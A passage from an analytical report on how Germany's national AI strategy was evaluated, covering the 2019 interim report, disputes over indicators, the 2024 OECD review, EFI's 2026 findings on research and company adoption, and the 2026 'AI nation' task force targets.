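Whether the first chair on the list counts as an AI professorship depends on the definition. Its holder works on data protection and security, and machine learning is only part of that work. Bitkom's survey covered chairs with AI at their core, so it may well have left this one out. It was the only one of the six chairs that had been filled when the CDU/CSU asked about the 150 professorships in October 2023. If the other four university centres were filling chairs at a similar pace, most of the 150 must have come from other routes.

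## How the strategy was evaluated and whether it worked

The 2018 strategy set several numerical targets for what the state would do, such as the 100 professorships and the 1,000 companies a year that AI trainers were to contact. The government set no target for how many German firms should be using AI by 2025, or for how many successful AI companies the country should have.

In 2019 the Commission of Experts on Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, called for measurable indicators. appliedAI, a Munich initiative for AI in business, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, did the same in *Mit Indikatoren zum Erfolg!* (2019). They complained that competing narratives dominated the debate about Germany's position in AI, and wanted regular monitoring to give it an empirical basis.

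### The first-year report

The government's interim report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, published in November 2019, lists what the ministries had started in each of the strategy's twelve fields of action. Since the strategy came out, the research ministry had announced 15 new funding measures. The economics ministry had 33 AI trainers at work, compared with the 20 promised for 2019, and had nearly doubled the EXIST budget for founders. The report also lists a contest to design an energy-efficient chip that detects heart rhythm disorders and a fund for theatre groups that work with AI. The ministries did not indicate which measures mattered most.

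The list shows that the government was keeping some of its more concrete promises after a year, but it is much less useful for judging effects. For instance, the entry on the trainers leaves out how many companies they had contacted, which was the actual target.

The government opened the report with statistics on Germany's position. The country ranked fifth in the world for AI publications, and the number of AI start-ups had risen by 62 per cent in a year, to 214. That count dates from June 2019, seven months after the cabinet adopted the strategy. The ministries had hardly begun to spend the money by then, so the strategy probably did not cause the rise.

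### The dispute over indicators

In autumn 2020, the FDP wrote that the government had set no criteria before the interim report, so nobody could assess the results objectively, and yet the state was about to add €2 billion. It asked why the government had decided against performance indicators. The government replied that it was compiling indicators and would keep developing them, but it did not name any. It could not yet say whether the measures funded by the extra €2 billion would have benchmarks. Each ministry monitored its own spending under the normal budget rules, which check for proper accounting more than for results.

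The government also had little data on specific questions. It had not used patent figures to analyse Germany's strengths and weaknesses in AI. The FDP cited two experts who believed that more AI researchers were leaving Germany than arriving, and the government had no findings of its own on this. It did supply the share of AI companies among spin-offs from the Max Planck Society, a large research organisation, which rose from 17 per cent in 2018 to 44 per cent in 2019. But the share had been 100 per cent in 2009 and zero in 2010, which suggests there are too few spin-offs for it to mean much.

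In its defence, the government pointed out that there is no generally accepted definition of an AI patent or an AI start-up. This makes measurement harder, but an imperfect definition can still show change over time if it stays the same from year to year.

When the cabinet adopted the 2020 update, Bitkom (2020) complained that it lacked clear priorities and that its many projects had no targets for later measuring success and correcting course. The association wanted more support for companies that use AI, so it was not a neutral judge of priorities. But its point about targets is hard to dispute, since the government had just left out the figure of 1,000 companies a year.

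In February 2021, the AfD Bundestag members Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz asked in *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* which indicators the government used and whether anyone outside it had evaluated the strategy. They also asked what people would have to know about AI, and how many would have to know it, before the government called its public information work a success.

### What the OECD found

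The three lead ministries evaluated the strategy in 2023 and 2024. They brought in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the government told the CDU/CSU in March 2024 that the OECD was comparing German AI with that of other countries on the government's behalf, and promised to present the result publicly.

The OECD published its *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* in June 2024. It compared Germany with other countries using statistics, interviewed people from across the German AI field, and drew on an OECD research programme that the German government funds. The government was therefore both the client and the subject of the review, and the passages on German policy are rather generous, though the criticism is still substantial. A bigger limitation is that comparing Germany with other countries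 doesn't show where it would have stood without the strategy.

The OECD rated German research among the best in the world and said it attracted talent. It also considered the country's supercomputers a major advantage, since most other European countries had too little computing power for AI. However, it called for an assessment of how widely researchers and firms could use them. It praised the practice of consulting workers when employers introduce AI, which had helped make attitudes towards AI at work generally positive.

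Most of the weaknesses were outside research. German companies were slower to adopt AI than those in the leading European countries, and manufacturing was slower than other German sectors. Start-ups had trouble finding venture capital and might move abroad. Most government data remained closed, and companies made little use of their industrial data. Employers complained of a shortage of AI specialists, but the OECD found that national skills surveys did not examine AI skills separately, so the size of the shortage was largely unknown.

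The findings on manufacturing and industrial data are the most awkward for the government because it forecast in 2018 that Germany could win in industrial AI. Over five years later, factories used AI less than the rest of the economy, and much of their data went unused. By 2024 there was little sign of the expected advantage, though the market may still develop and the forecast could yet prove right.

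The OECD also criticised how the government organised its AI policy. Ministries ran their own initiatives under their own rules, without central coordination, and the Länder moved at different speeds in areas such as health and data protection. The OECD recommended that the Chancellery take charge. It also wanted the government to focus on the sectors where AI would matter most, which is close to Bitkom's complaint about priorities. According to a summary on the OECD's policy site, *OECD AI Review of Germany*, it also recommended requiring the publication of non-sensitive government data.

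### Strong research, few products

EFI returned to the subject in its 2026 report to the government. Its *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) concludes that Germany and the EU are strong in research, middling in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

German researchers published 14,415 papers on AI in 2024, more than those of any other EU country and the fifth most in the world, behind China, the United States, India and Britain. Germany also ranked fifth in the 2019 interim report, with Japan rather than India among the four countries ahead of it. The two rankings may count papers differently, but they don't show that Germany moved up. Holding fifth place was still something of an achievement, because the number of AI publications worldwide had nearly quadrupled in five years, according to the OECD.

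Germany ranked fifth in patents for 2020 to 2022, behind the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. Most of its applications came from large companies such as Siemens and Bosch, which had their own research budgets long before the strategy.

To assess products, EFI used a list of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2023 and 2025, nine came from Germany and eleven from France. Most of the German models came from research institutions, often working with American partners, and EFI names only three German companies with a model on the list. Germany nonetheless had 1,980 AI companies in February 2025, the most in the EU and the seventh most in the world.

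Spending follows a similar pattern. EFI put total German spending on AI in 2023, public and private, at roughly €20 billion, or 0.53 per cent of economic output, compared with 0.75 per cent in the EU and 1.22 per cent in the United States. About half of the German money went into research and development, against roughly a quarter in the EU as a whole. Most of the strategy's firmest commitments, such as the professorships and the centres, reinforced what Germany was already good at, although the government's additional funds were far too small to have created this imbalance.

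EFI gives a worse picture of Germany's computing power than the OECD does. It estimated that large German data centres had computing power equal to about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. American capacity was orders of magnitude larger, though the comparison is rough because the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large data centres. The AI facility around the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich alone has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. The facility is partly a success for the supercomputing plans in the 2020 update, but it is also part of a European programme. Because the state runs most of Germany's AI computing capacity, EU state aid rules let companies use it only for early-stage work, before they compete in the market.

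### Use in companies

Few German companies used AI when the strategy began. In its question to the federal government, the FDP quoted a 2019 finding by the consultancy PwC that 4 per cent of companies were already using AI and another 2 per cent were introducing it. In June 2020 Bitkom reported that only one company in seven planned to spend anything on AI that year.

Among German firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 11.6 per cent in 2023 to 26.0 per cent in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported by EFI. Germany ranked eighth in the EU that year, well behind Denmark at 42.0 per cent and Finland at 37.8 per cent.

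These figures are not directly comparable with the one from 2019, because PwC and Eurostat surveyed different groups of companies. Bitkom's surveys differ from both. For its 2025 study, Bitkom (2026) surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees, which leaves out the smaller firms that use AI least. The safest comparison is between Eurostat's figures for 2023 and 2025. Even in those, a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its production with AI, as EFI points out.

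The rise in AI use is too large to be an artefact of the surveys. But it came mostly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI available to any office with an internet connection. Use grew across Europe, including in countries with quite different policies. German firms that subscribed to a chatbot in 2024 probably did not need the strategy's AI trainers or new professorships to do so.

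One pattern in the 2025 figures is more favourable to the strategy:

| Employees | German firms using AI | EU firms using AI | German lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 23.1% | 17.0% | 6.1 |
| 50 to 249 | 35.6% | 30.4% | 5.2 |
| 250 or more | 57.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 |

Germany's lead over the EU average is largest among smaller firms, the strategy's main business audience. This is weak evidence that the trainers and advice centres worked, because German small firms may have been ahead before 2018 and the EU average includes much poorer countries. Germany is behind its northern neighbours overall.

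At least one funding programme for smaller companies had far more applicants than it could fund, so an evaluator could compare firms that narrowly won support with similar firms that narrowly missed it. The difference in their later use of AI would be a fair estimate of the funding's effect, which the OECD's comparison of whole countries could not provide.

### The state as a user of AI

In 2018 the government also wanted to use AI itself and to make its data "open by default". The OECD found that most government data were still closed in 2024, so the government had largely missed its open-data aim. EFI wrote in 2026 that many questions about AI in public administration remained unsettled. The government was planning a common digital platform for the authorities, the *Deutschland-Stack*, but EFI found its design still unclear and asked for firm timetables and indicators of its effect.

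A trustworthy European cloud has also proved hard to achieve. In October 2019 the research and economics ministries presented Gaia-X, a project for a secure European data infrastructure. Six years later, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service that would bring OpenAI's models to German authorities through the Delos Cloud, which is built on Microsoft technology. EFI warned that American authorities could access the data even though the servers are in the EU.

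### From revision to "AI nation"

Olaf Scholz's government meant to revise the strategy. In November 2023 the research ministry published an AI action plan, which it described as an advance contribution to a government-wide revision. In March 2024 the CDU/CSU asked for the revision's timetable. According to Deutscher Bundestag records, the government pointed to an earlier answer and listed nine dates or groups of meetings since August 2022 at which ministries had discussed the strategy. Most were cabinet retreats or general sessions on digital policy, and only two entries, a meeting of department heads and a set of five workshops, were specifically about AI.

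The cabinet does not appear to have adopted a second update before that government's term ended in early 2025. In May 2025 Bitkom asked for a merger of the scattered funding programmes and a national strategy with a plan for applying AI, much as it had in 2020.

Friedrich Merz's government set up an AI task force in July 2026. The task force worked under Markus Richter, a state secretary in the new digital ministry, wrote Hesse (2026) in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*. Its first job was to take stock of the government's existing AI measures, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026). The government still needed this inventory more than seven years after the first strategy, which supports the OECD's criticism of coordination.

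The task force reported in November 2026, with 18 key measures and the aim of making Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. This time the plan included numerical targets for results, which the news agency dpa listed in the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026). By 2030, at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones should use AI, and the number of AI start-ups should triple. More than 10 per cent of economic output should be AI-based, and 90 per cent of federal authorities should use at least one AI application for their core tasks. The task force is to meet at least quarterly, and regular monitoring is meant to show whether the measures need adjusting.

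This largely meets the criticism of 2020, but some of the targets are poor tests of policy. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of German firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 55 per cent around 2029 without any new measures. The output target is also a poor test because it depends on what counts as AI-based. Nor was it new, since the research ministry had set a goal of 10 per cent in a roadmap in May (BMFTR 2026). The ministry also wrote in the Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap* that it would have to keep working out how to measure effects.

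The government kept the 2018 aim of spreading AI among smaller companies and made it more precise. It also remains hopeful about industrial AI, and now wants specialised models for industries where German firms have data that others lack.

Germany's ambition to lead has become more defensive. The task force warned that the gap with the United States and China could keep growing, and that the next 12 to 18 months would be decisive for narrowing it. The government has broadened its aim beyond the 2018 focus on weak AI and now wants secure access to the world's most capable models, with European ones as a fallback. In *Digitalgipfel*, an article in the newspaper taz, Bergt (2026) reported that experts advised Germany against entering a race at all.

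The sharpest criticism came in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a donor-funded digital rights group. The group said that many of the measures had appeared in earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies, and that the new measures still lacked money or legal backing. It noted that only ministries had sat on the task force, and that the 2030 deadline falls a year after the current parliamentary term ends. Two years earlier, the OECD had called for civil society to have a bigger say.

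The group also thought that the two social goals of 2018, responsible use and a broad public dialogue, had lost ground. Hesse lists safe use and participation in society among the report's main fields of action, so the government has not formally dropped them. But the Zentrum found hardly any measures for them, and little on how Germany wanted to use the EU's AI Act. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, published on the news site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) similarly complained that the government had talked about growth and the use of data at the summit where it presented the report, and had missed the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.
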